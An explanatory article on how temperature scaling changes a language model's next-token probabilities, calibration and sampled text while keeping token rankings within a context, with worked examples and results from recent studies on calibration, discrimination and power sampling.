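# How temperature scaling and calibration change a language model's probabilities but not its token rankings

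## What does temperature do to a model's next-token probabilities?

Temperature scaling divides all of a language model's next-token scores by one positive number, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. People use it to make generated text more or less random or, with a temperature fitted to data, to make a model's confidence match how often it is right. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, call it the most popular method for both. Both uses change the tokens' probabilities, sometimes by a lot, but keep the tokens in the same order, which makes it hard to say whether the model still computes the same thing.

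### From scores to probabilities

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It takes in a context, meaning the prompt and the tokens so far, and computes one real number for every token in the vocabulary. That number is the token's logit, z. Logits can be negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials:

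pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again.

If a vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, about 11.107, gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The arithmetic is the same for real vocabularies, which have many thousands of tokens.

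When we divide one token's probability by another's, the sum in the denominator drops out. The logarithm of the ratio, the log-odds of the two tokens, is then just the difference of their logits:

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ

Here A leads B by 1, so A is e ≈ 2.718 times as probable as B, and B is likewise 2.718 times as probable as C. Only the gaps between logits matter. If we add the same constant c to every logit, it cancels:

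exp(zᵢ + c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + c) = eᶜ exp(zᵢ) / (eᶜ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = pᵢ

Logits of 102, 101 and 100 therefore give exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Programmers routinely subtract the largest logit from every logit before exponentiating, which prevents overflow without changing the probabilities. For the same reason, nobody can recover the original logits from the probabilities alone. The logarithms of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which have the same gaps as 2, 1 and 0 but are each lower by about 2.41, the log-partition value (the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits).

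### Dividing by a temperature

With a temperature T, the softmax becomes

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

and T = 1 gives back the original probabilities. Many papers write the same thing with the inverse temperature β = 1/T, which multiplies the logits. The log-odds of any two tokens are now (zᵢ − zⱼ)/T, so temperature multiplies every log-odds in the distribution by the same factor, 1/T.

Temperature scaling divides the difference between any two tokens' logits by T. Since T is positive, the token with the higher logit stays ahead and tied tokens stay tied. Any T other than 1 changes the size of every nonzero difference, and so changes the probabilities unless all the logits are equal. The differences keep their proportions, so if token A's logit lead over C is twice its lead over B, that ratio holds at every temperature.

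| T | Logits after division | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.367 | 0.332 | 0.301 | 1.10 |

Adding 100 to each of the original logits doesn't change any of these probabilities. At T = 2, for example, 102, 101 and 100 become 51, 50.5 and 50, which are still one half apart.

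Someone who can see only the probabilities can still apply a temperature by raising each probability to the power β and dividing by the new total. Mattei and Loureiro show that tempering the log-probabilities gives the same result as tempering the logits, because the two differ by a constant, which cancels. For T = 2, the power is one half. The square roots of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 are about 0.816, 0.495 and 0.300, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, as in the table.

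Raising the temperature takes probability from the most likely token and gives it to the least likely one, but tokens ranked in between can gain or lose. The derivative of log pᵢ with respect to β is zᵢ minus the probability-weighted mean of the logits. So as the temperature falls, a token gains probability only while its logit is above that mean. At T = 1 the mean in the example is about 1.58, and only A's logit is above it. If B's logit were 1.5 instead of 1, its probability would rise and then fall as the temperature dropped, from close to 0.333 at a very high temperature to 0.363 at T = 2, 0.348 at T = 1 and 0.265 at T = 0.5. B would stay in second place throughout.

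As T approaches infinity, every gap shrinks towards zero and the distribution approaches uniform, which here means a third for each token. As T approaches 0, the gaps grow without bound and the top token's probability approaches 1. If several tokens share the highest logit, they split the probability equally in this limit, so logits of 2, 2 and 0 would tend to probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. *Sparse Knowledge Distillation* (2026) treats this case explicitly. T = 0 is undefined because it would mean dividing by zero. Software that accepts it usually takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding.

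Whether a temperature counts as high depends on the gaps between the logits. Two tokens whose logits differ by 10 have a probability ratio of about 22,000 at T = 1 and about 1.1 at T = 100.

The name "temperature" comes from statistical physics. A system in thermal equilibrium occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−βE), where β is inversely proportional to the physical temperature. This is called the Boltzmann distribution. If we treat each token as a state whose energy is its negative logit, the softmax with temperature is the Boltzmann distribution over tokens.

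Temperature became widely known in machine learning through *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which describes how to train a small network on the probabilities of a large one. Both networks use the same high temperature during this training, which makes the large network's probabilities more even, and the small network returns to T = 1 afterward. Temperature later became a standard setting for generating text, though not every provider still offers it. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists it among the sampling settings that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports.

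### Entropy rises with temperature

"More random" has an exact meaning for a single distribution. Its entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. For three tokens the maximum is log 3, about 1.10 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The last column of the table climbs towards that value, and this is no accident of the example. For any fixed set of logits,

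dH/dβ = −β Var(z)

where Var(z) is the variance of the logit of a token that we draw from the tempered distribution. A variance cannot be negative, so entropy never rises with β, which is to say that it never falls as T rises. It stands still only when the variance is zero, and for finite logits that requires all of them to be equal.

Mattei and Loureiro give a short proof. If Z(β) is the sum of the terms exp(βzⱼ), then log pᵢ = βzᵢ − log Z(β), so the entropy equals log Z(β) minus β times the mean logit. The first derivative of log Z(β) is the mean logit, and the second is the variance of the logits. When we differentiate the entropy, the mean logit terms therefore cancel, leaving −β Var(z). In the example, the variance at T = 1 is about 0.42, so raising β from 1 to 1.1 should lower the entropy by roughly 0.04. Direct calculation gives a drop from 0.832 to 0.790.

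Lowering the temperature reduces uncertainty by most reasonable measures, not just entropy. A theorem that goes back to Marshall and Olkin in 1965 establishes that, for every k, the k largest probabilities add up to at least as much at the lower temperature as they did before. This relation is known as majorisation, and it is a much stronger condition than a decrease in entropy.

Of all the distributions with a given entropy, temperature scaling produces the one closest to the original by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. For example, many distributions over A, B and C have an entropy of 1.02 nats, and the T = 2 distribution is the closest of these to the original. Mattei and Loureiro state this result for any distribution that has a single most probable token and no zero probabilities.

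The effects described above apply to a single next-token distribution in one context. They don't cover the entropy of the long chain of distributions that produces a whole text.

### Whether the probabilities are any good

To decide which temperature is right, we need to compare the model's probabilities with what actually happens. There are two common ways to do this.

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) describes this in terms of a predicted class and a confidence. Of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, we expect 80 to be correct. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence. We can't check this directly with finite data, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any predictions share exactly the same value.

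The usual workaround is to compute the expected calibration error. We sort the predictions into bins by confidence (Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width). In each bin, we take the absolute difference between average confidence and the fraction of correct predictions. Then we average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Zero is the best value. The measure uses only the top prediction, so it doesn't capture how the remaining probability is spread. A model can also have a low error and still predict poorly. For example, a model that ignored the context and always gave each token its overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated but nearly useless.

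Cross-entropy loss, which developers also minimise when they first train a language model on text, does reward more informative predictions. It is the average, over all positions in a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If C comes next in the example, the loss is 2.41 at T = 1, 1.68 at T = 2 and 4.14 at T = 0.5. If A comes next, the order reverses, and the losses are 0.41, 0.68 and 0.14. A sharp distribution gives a low loss when it is right and a high loss when it is wrong. On average over many cases, the loss is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

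Suppose the model produces logits 2, 1 and 0 for tokens A, B and C in many contexts, and that the next token is A in about 50.6% of them, B in 30.7% and C in 18.6%. I chose these frequencies to match the T = 2 row. At T = 1, the model gives A a probability of 66.5% but is right 50.6% of the time, so its expected calibration error is about 0.16. The error is about 0.36 at T = 0.5 and zero at T = 2. The average cross-entropy loss is 1.50 at T = 0.5, 1.09 at T = 1 and 1.02 at T = 2. Accuracy is 50.6% at all three temperatures because A is always the top token. Fitting a temperature means searching for the value with the lowest loss on real data, where the contexts differ but the same temperature applies to all of them.

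### What counts as the output

Two mathematical functions are the same if they give the same output for every input. Whether a model at T = 2 is the same function as the model at T = 1 therefore depends on which of several things we count as the model's output.

Mattei and Loureiro call the logits the output. On that view, temperature is applied after the output and leaves the model unchanged. One can also count the division by temperature as the model's last step, in which case the new logits are 1, 0.5 and 0 and the function has changed. If the output is the probability distribution, the models with and without the division differ in every context where the logits are not all equal, but if it is the token ranking or only the top token, they always agree.

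Guo and colleagues treat the network's output as a predicted class and a confidence in that class. Changing the temperature changes the confidence but not the class. Someone chatting with a model usually sees only text, not logits or probabilities, and temperature affects that text through a long series of sampled tokens.

Whether a model is still the same function after temperature scaling depends on the criterion used. Even the ranking, which seems the safest criterion, is guaranteed to stay the same only for tokens within a single context. People also compare probabilities across contexts and across whole texts, and the guarantee doesn't cover those comparisons.

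## Which orderings survive a change of temperature, and which do not?

Changing the temperature preserves both the order of the tokens within a single context and the ratios between their log-odds. It preserves much less across contexts. For example, a model can be more confident about one question than another at T = 1 but less confident about it at T = 0.5, even though the token ranking for each question stays the same.

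### Inside one context

Temperature divides every gap between logits by the same number, T, so it cannot change the ratio of one gap to another. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 rank tokens A, B and C in the same order as logits of 2, 1.9 and 0, but the gap between A and B is half the gap between A and C in the first set and one twentieth in the second. No single temperature can turn the first set into the second, because T would have to be 10 for the gap between A and B and 1 for the gap between A and C.

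The probabilities show the mismatch. Logits of 2, 1.9 and 0 give A, B and C probabilities of 0.490, 0.444 and 0.066. Raising the temperature to 2.2 for logits of 2, 1 and 0 also lowers A's probability to about 0.49, but B then has 0.31 and C has 0.20.

Changing the temperature can turn one set of logits into another only if the second can be made from the first by multiplying every logit by the same positive number and adding a constant. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 49,999 independent gaps between logits, and temperature changes only their common scale. To test whether two distributions differ only in temperature, one can plot the log-probabilities from one against those from the other. The points must fall on a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the two inverse temperatures. Some other calibration methods keep the ranking but produce a curve instead of a line.

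Even within one context, the guarantee covers the order of individual tokens, but not necessarily of groups of tokens. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.45 and ten others have 0.055 each. At T = 1, the ten together have 0.55, more than the top token. At T = 0.5, they have only 0.13 and the top token has 0.87. This matters when several tokens express the same answer, such as "8" and "eight". If we add up their probabilities, the most probable answer may depend on the temperature, even though the most probable token doesn't.

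### Confidence across contexts

We can compare that context, Y, with a context X in which three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The top token in X is more probable than the top token in Y at T = 1, but much less probable at T = 0.5.

| T | Top token in X | Top token in Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.870 |
| 0.9 | 0.502 | 0.508 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
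| 2 | 0.469 | 0.222 |

To see why, divide each of the other tokens' probabilities at T = 1 by the top token's, and call the results r₁, r₂ and so on. The top token's probability at inverse temperature β is then

p_top(β) = 1 / (1 + r₁^β + r₂^β + …)

In X the ratios are 0.98 and 0.02, which add up to 1. In Y there are ten ratios of about 0.122, which add up to 1.22, so Y's top token is less probable than X's. Setting T = 0.5 squares every ratio. In X, 0.98 becomes 0.96, so the second token remains almost as probable as the first. In Y, each 0.122 becomes about 0.015, and the ten add up to only 0.15, so Y's top token is now more probable than X's. The order changes at a temperature of about 0.91.

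Low temperatures favour contexts where the top token is well ahead of every other token, however many others there are. At high temperatures the number of tokens matters more. As T grows without bound, the top token's probability tends to a third in X and an eleventh in Y. (A real language model has the same vocabulary in every context, so there the limit is the same everywhere, but at ordinary temperatures contexts still differ in how many tokens have any real chance.)

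Ranking contexts by entropy can also give a different order when the temperature changes. At T = 1, entropy is 0.74 nats in X and 1.95 in Y, so X looks more certain by this measure too. At T = 0.5, it is 0.695 in X and 0.686 in Y, so Y looks slightly more certain.

Contexts keep their order at every temperature when ranked by one measure of confidence, the log-odds of the top token against the second. These log-odds are about 0.02 in X and 2.10 in Y. Temperature divides both by the same number, so Y always has the higher value. However, this measure leaves out every token below second place.

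With only two options there is nothing below second place to leave out. If the logits differ by g, the more probable option has a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

At any fixed T, this rises with g, so the context with the larger gap has the higher confidence at every temperature. If the top option has probability 0.8 in one context and 0.7 in another, these become 0.94 and 0.84 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.60 at T = 2. This ordering is guaranteed only when the softmax has exactly two options. If "Yes" and "No" are two tokens in a full vocabulary and we read off their probabilities without renormalizing over the pair, the order can reverse, as it did for X and Y.

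### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People mostly compare confidence across contexts to decide which answers to trust. The usual measure of how well that works is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

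AUROC measures discrimination, which is separate from calibration. If a model gives one right answer and one wrong answer, both with a confidence of 0.5, it is perfectly calibrated and its AUROC is 0.5. If its confidence is instead 0.9 in the wrong answer and 0.99 in the right one, its AUROC is 1 but it is very badly calibrated.

Yousef, Traoré and Briguglio (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, prove that AUROC does not change when we put every score through the same strictly increasing function. Each threshold on the old scores has a matching threshold on the new ones that picks out the same cases, so every point on the curve stays where it was. A function that is flat in places can turn different scores into ties, and then the guarantee fails. For two options, a change of temperature is a strictly increasing function of the old confidence, so AUROC should not change.

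Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues tested this on real models in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026). They asked language models whether one variable directly causes another, for pairs of variables from six published causal graphs, and combined the different spellings of each answer to get one logit for "Yes" and one for "No". For two of the models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen2.5-72B, they then rescaled the saved logits at a range of temperatures. No answer changed. As the temperature rose, Gemma's calibration error and Brier score both fell. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Qwen's calibration changed less. AUROC stayed nearly the same for both models.

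In exact arithmetic it would have stayed the same. Rounding most likely caused the small change, because many of the confidences in this study are very close to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, logit gaps of 17 and 25 both give a probability of exactly 1, so they tie. A higher temperature shrinks the gaps enough for the two probabilities to differ again.

Across the five largest models in the study, logit-based confidence had an average AUROC of 0.582, not far above chance. That left a lot of room for improvement, but changing the temperature could not improve it.

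In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in a more practical setting. In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and passes the other questions to a person. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes gives a risk-coverage curve. The researchers wanted 75% accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from models that answered 57% to 59% of all the questions correctly.

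Luo and colleagues tested one model that had been trained with rewards for correct answers alone and that wrote down a confidence with each answer. Even with the confidence threshold at 1.0, the strictest possible, it was right on only 66.6% of the validation questions it answered. Temperature scaling compressed its confidences to between 0.38 and 0.62, so the strictest threshold became 0.62, where accuracy was again 66.6%. The model stated these confidences in its output rather than having them computed from logits, but the same logic applies because scaling adjusts each answer's single confidence without changing the order. Improving the accuracy required a different order, so Luo and colleagues trained a model with a reward that depended on how its confidences ranked right and wrong answers. It reached 78.9% accuracy on separate test questions, although it answered only 3% of them.

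### When temperature does improve discrimination

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found that a single fitted temperature made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones (*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*). This seems at first to contradict the other two studies.

They worked with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of short factual questions, each with 2,000 test questions. For every question they sampled ten answers and used a second model to group the answers that meant the same thing, such as "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice". They tried several ways to turn the groups into a confidence distribution, one of which adds up the length-adjusted likelihoods of the answers in each group. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the resulting distribution over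 meanings. It is low when the sampled answers mostly agree, so answers should be correct more often when it is low.

The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy for Qwen-2.5-7B with this likelihood-based measure. Lamb and colleagues chose the final answer in two ways, from the group with the highest confidence and by greedy decoding. They compared two fixed temperatures from earlier work with one they fitted on separate questions.

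| Questions | Final answer | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Top group | 0.761 | 0.833 | 0.865 |
| TriviaQA | Greedy | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.844 |
| Natural Questions | Top group | 0.691 | 0.752 | 0.795 |
| Natural Questions | Greedy | 0.689 | 0.745 | 0.737 |
| SQuAD | Top group | 0.605 | 0.655 | 0.704 |
| SQuAD | Greedy | 0.595 | 0.653 | 0.717 |

Unlike the earlier studies, in which Kumar and colleagues rescaled two saved logits and Luo and colleagues rescaled one stated number, Lamb and colleagues applied the temperature to every next-token distribution before sampling. Each temperature therefore produced a new set of ten answers, new groups and a new entropy. The new entropies need not be an increasing function of the old ones, so their order can change. When the final answer comes from the top group, that answer can also change, and so can whether it is correct.

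Greedy decoding gives the same answer at every temperature, so the same questions count as right or wrong. In the greedy rows, AUROC still rises from 0.755 to 0.844 on TriviaQA, so a good part of the gain must come from a change in how the questions rank by uncertainty.

Contexts X and Y show how that can happen. If they are two questions with one-token answers and we sample each ten times, we expect the top answer about 5 times for X and 4.5 times for Y at T = 1, but about 5.1 times for X and 8.7 times for Y at T = 0.5. Lowering the temperature reverses the order of the expected counts. If only Y's top answer is right, the pair is now in the correct order and AUROC goes up, but if only X's is right, AUROC goes down.

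So a temperature that improves calibration is not mathematically guaranteed to improve discrimination, though it usually did in these experiments. On Natural Questions with greedy answers, the fitted temperature discriminated slightly worse than T = 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions, the AUROC of one of the seven confidence measures fell from 0.739 at T = 0.5 to 0.709 at the fitted temperature.

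The labels on the two fixed settings, T = 1 and T = 0.5, may have been swapped. For Qwen on Natural Questions, the reported calibration error of the likelihood-based measure was 0.473 at T = 1 and 0.318 at T = 0.5. Qwen gets only about a third of these questions right, so errors that large almost certainly mean overconfidence. A lower temperature should make the sampled answers agree more, which would make overconfidence worse, but the reported error is smaller at T = 0.5. The fitted temperature beats both settings in most of the comparisons, so the main finding holds either way, but I wouldn't use these figures to argue that T = 0.5 discriminates better than T = 1.

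### Sampling cut-offs

Programs that generate text often discard the less likely tokens before they sample. Top-k sampling keeps the k tokens with the highest probabilities. This choice depends only on the ranking, so top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature, as long as the program breaks ties the same way. The program can apply top-k before or after the temperature and get the same probabilities. For example, if tokens A, B and C have logits of 2, 1 and 0, then with k = 2 and T = 2, A gets about 0.62 and B about 0.38 in either order.

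Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, goes down the ranking until the probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. That makes it sensitive to temperature. With p = 0.85 and the temperature applied first, the same three logits give:

| T | Running totals | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | A |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.910 | A, B |
| 2 | 0.506, 0.814, 1 | A, B, C |

The top-p set grows from one token to two at a temperature of about 0.53, and from two to three at about 1.52. Lowering the temperature can never add a token to the set, because the k largest probabilities add up to at least as much at the lower temperature. If the program applies top-p first and the temperature second, it keeps A and B at every temperature. Two programs with the same settings can therefore choose from different tokens if they apply these steps in a different order.

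With a real vocabulary, the sets can change size far more than this. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Kotla and Kotla (2025) built sets from Gemma-2B's cumulative probabilities after cutting its vocabulary from 256,000 tokens to 55,721. Their method works like top-p but chooses the threshold from separate data so that the set contains the actual next token about 90% of the time. The sets averaged 142 tokens at T = 1, 34.2 at T = 0.5 and 4.3 at T = 0.1, and contained the actual next token in 90.8%, 90.5% and 89.7% of cases, respectively.

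Temperature did not change any token's rank here, so in any one context the smaller set is the top part of the larger one. It did change how many tokens each context's set contained. If temperature had also kept the order of these cumulative scores across all contexts, choosing a new threshold at each temperature would have produced the same sets. The exact sizes deserve some caution, because at T = 0.05 the sets contained the right token only 72.3% of the time, and a threshold chosen this way should have kept that figure close to 90%.

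## Does the same token ranking at every step produce the same text?

Greedy decoding, which takes the top token at each step, produces the same text at every temperature. The first token is always the same, so the next context is the same, and so on to the end of the text. Sampling can produce different text at different temperatures, and so can searching for the most probable whole text, even though every token ranking stays the same.

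Greedy decoding has two small exceptions, ties and rounding. If two tokens tie for first place, the text depends on which one the program takes, but a fixed rule for ties keeps the text the same. Dividing two logits by a temperature and rounding the results can't reverse their order, but it can make them equal. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 24.125 and 24.25 are neighbouring values, and dividing either by 0.75 gives 32.25 after rounding. The program may then take the token that used to be second. Every later context contains that token, so the rest of the text can change too. Rounding rarely creates such ties in software that converts the logits to 32 bits before dividing.

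### A two-token example

Suppose a model writes texts of two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6. C always follows A, while D and E each follow B half the time. Multiplying along each path gives the text AC a probability of 0.4, and BD and BE 0.3 each. If we apply a temperature to each next-token distribution, as ordinary sampling does, we get:

| T | AC | BD | BE |
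|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.449 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.308 | 0.346 | 0.346 |
| 0.25 | 0.165 | 0.418 | 0.418 |

The most probable text is AC at T = 1, but BD and BE tie for most probable at T = 0.5. The change happens at a temperature of about 0.585. The token rankings are the same in every row, with B ahead of A, C certain after A, and D and E tied after B.

Using the same random numbers doesn't guarantee the same text either. Suppose the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks A if the number is below A's probability and B otherwise. A draw of 0.35 gives A at T = 1 but B at T = 0.5, where A's probability is 0.308. The model then predicts the second token from a different context at each temperature.

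Temperature can also change the result of a search for the most probable text. Checking all three texts finds AC at T = 1 and BD or BE at T = 0.5. Beam search uses less computation by extending several partial texts at once and keeping only the most probable few after each step. If it keeps two, it finds the same texts as the full search in this example. If it keeps one, it is greedy decoding, which starts with B at every temperature and so misses AC at T = 1. Temperature doesn't affect a search that always scores texts by their T = 1 probabilities.

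### Normalizing at every step

The reversal comes from the division that makes each next-token distribution add up to 1. With β = 1/T, the probability of a text of n tokens under ordinary temperature sampling is

P(text) = p(text)^β / (S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ)

where p(text) is the text's probability at T = 1. Each S belongs to one step. It is the sum, over every token in the vocabulary, of that token's T = 1 probability raised to the power β.

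The numerator keeps texts in their original order, because raising positive numbers to a positive power never reverses them. The denominator can reverse them, because S depends on the context and different texts pass through different contexts. At T = 0.5, S is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 at the first step for all three texts. At the second step it is 1² = 1 after A, and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after B. So we have:

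- AC: 0.4² / (0.52 × 1) = 0.16 / 0.52 ≈ 0.308
- BD: 0.3² / (0.52 × 0.5) = 0.09 / 0.26 ≈ 0.346

AC is ahead in the numerators, 0.16 to 0.09, but dividing by 0.5 doubles BD's value and puts it in front.

When β is above 1, S equals 1 in a context where one token is certain and gets smaller as the probability spreads out. For n equally likely tokens, S is n^(1−β). Dividing by a smaller S gives a larger result, so lowering the temperature at each step favours texts that pass through uncertain contexts more than p(text)^β alone would.

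### A temperature for whole texts

We can avoid this by raising the probability of each complete text to the power β and normalizing once over all texts, which gives the power distribution. At β = 2, AC has probability 0.16/0.34 ≈ 0.471, and BD and BE have about 0.265 each. This is temperature scaling applied to whole texts instead of tokens, so it preserves the ranking of texts at every β.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, describe it as a common misconception that sampling every token at a low temperature produces the power distribution. To show the difference, they compare the weight that each method gives to a candidate next token. If v is the token and f stands for any possible continuation after it, the token's ordinary probability is the sum of p(v, f) over all f. The two weights are then:

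- Token-level temperature: (Σ_f p(v, f))^β
- Power distribution: Σ_f p(v, f)^β

Token-level temperature adds up the probabilities of the possible continuations, then raises the total to the power β. The power distribution raises each continuation's probability to the power β before adding. Karan and Du call the first an exponent of sums and the second a sum of exponents.

Token A in the example has only one future, so both methods give it a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 at β = 2. For B, token-level temperature gives (0.3 + 0.3)² = 0.36, but the power distribution gives 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, which is only slightly more than A's weight. At β = 4, the power distribution gives A a weight of 0.0256 and B only 0.0162, so A becomes the more probable first token, with a probability of about 0.61. The two tokens switch order at a β of about 2.41.

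The power distribution therefore preserves the order of texts but can change the order of tokens within a context, while token-level temperature does the reverse.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, write the relationship as a product:

Σ_f p(v, f)^β = p(v)^β × Σ_f p(f | v)^β

The first factor is the weight from ordinary temperature, and the second depends only on what may follow the token. In the example at β = 2, the second factor is 1 for A and 0.5 for B. Nothing follows the last token of a text, so the two methods give the same probabilities there.

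Earlier in a text, token-level temperature and the power distribution can disagree almost completely. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for texts of two tokens. For example, suppose the first token is either A, which has probability 0.1 and one certain continuation, or B, which has probability 0.9 and a thousand equally likely continuations. At β = 2, token-level temperature gives A a probability of about 1%, while the power distribution gives it about 93%.

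Ji and colleagues use a small example to explain why this might help with reasoning. A model answers "what is 2+2" by first choosing PLAN, with probability 0.4, or GUESS, with probability 0.6. PLAN leads to the right answer 95% of the time and GUESS 55% of the time, so at T = 1 the model is right 71% of the time. With token-level temperature at β = 4, the probability of GUESS rises to 0.835, and the model is right about 74% of the time. The power distribution at β = 4 is right about 86% of the time, because it gives most of the probability to the single most likely text, which is PLAN followed by the answer 4. The benefit depends on the more probable texts also being correct, as they are in this example.

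The power distribution is far harder to sample from because normalizing it takes a sum over all possible texts, while normalizing a next-token distribution takes only a sum over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens.

### Lower temperature can make texts less predictable

Lowering the temperature never raises the entropy of a single next-token distribution, but Mattei and Loureiro show that it can raise the entropy of whole texts. In their example, a text has two tokens, each either 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. If the first is 0, the second is almost always 0, with only a 0.01 probability of being 1. If the first is 1, the second is nearly a coin toss, with a 0.51 probability of being 1.

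The entropy of the text is the entropy of the first token plus the average entropy of the second:

H(text) = H(first) + P(first = 0) × H(second | 0) + P(first = 1) × H(second | 1)

Working this out in nats gives:

| β | T | P(first = 1) | H(first) | Average H(second) | H(text) | H(text), power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.510 | 0.693 | 0.381 | 1.074 | 1.074 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.530 | 0.691 | 0.366 | 1.058 | 0.689 |
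| 10 | 0.1 | 0.599 | 0.674 | 0.403 | 1.077 | 0.024 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.769 | 0.541 | 0.416 | 0.957 | 0.000 |

Between β = 1 and β = 3, entropy falls, mostly because the small uncertainty after 0 disappears. Between β = 3 and β = 10, it rises to slightly more than at β = 1. Each next-token distribution is still becoming more certain, but the first token is increasingly likely to be 1, and the second token is much harder to predict after a 1 than after a 0. For a while, this outweighs the entropy lost within each distribution.

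Mattei and Loureiro's main text appears to swap 0 and 1. It describes the first token as increasingly likely to be 0 and the second as less predictable after 0, but with their parameters both statements are true of 1 instead. The mechanism in their appendix and the counterexample itself are correct.

The rise is only about 0.02 nats, and it occurs at temperatures that few people use. Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether it matters for real models. Their example also shows a larger difference between the two methods. At T = 1, the most probable text is 00, with a probability of about 0.485. As β grows, the power distribution puts nearly all its probability on 00, while token-level temperature scaling concentrates on the greedy text, 11, which has a probability of only about 0.26 at T = 1.

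### Power sampling on real models

Karan and Du built a program that samples approximately from the power distribution without computing the sum over all texts. It uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample when only the ratios between probabilities are available. With β = 4, it works as follows:

1. Generate a block of up to 192 tokens at T = 0.25.
2. Choose a random position in the text so far, and regenerate everything from there to the end, again at T = 0.25.
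3. Accept the new version, or keep the old one, with a probability that depends on how likely each version is and how likely the program was to propose it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add another block and start again from step 2, up to 3,072 tokens.

The acceptance probability in step 3 is

min{1, [p(new)^β × q(old)] / [p(old)^β × q(new)]}

where q is the probability of proposing that version. The unknown sum over all texts would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Because the proposals come from T = 1/β, much of the rest cancels too. What remains is the product of the S values along the new version divided by the same product along the old one. Step 3 therefore corrects for exactly the factors that ordinary temperature sampling introduces.

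Karan and Du tested power sampling on MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems), HumanEval (164 programming problems) and the Diamond subset of GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions). They compared it with reinforcement learning, partly to find out whether such training merely sharpens a model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with ordinary sampling, low-temperature sampling and power sampling. The last two columns give power sampling's advantage over low-temperature sampling in percentage points, first in Karan and Du's results and then in Zhou and colleagues' repeat of the comparison.

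| Model | Test | T = 1 | T = 0.25 | Power sampling | Advantage | Advantage, Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 3.6 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 9.8 | 2.5 |
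| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
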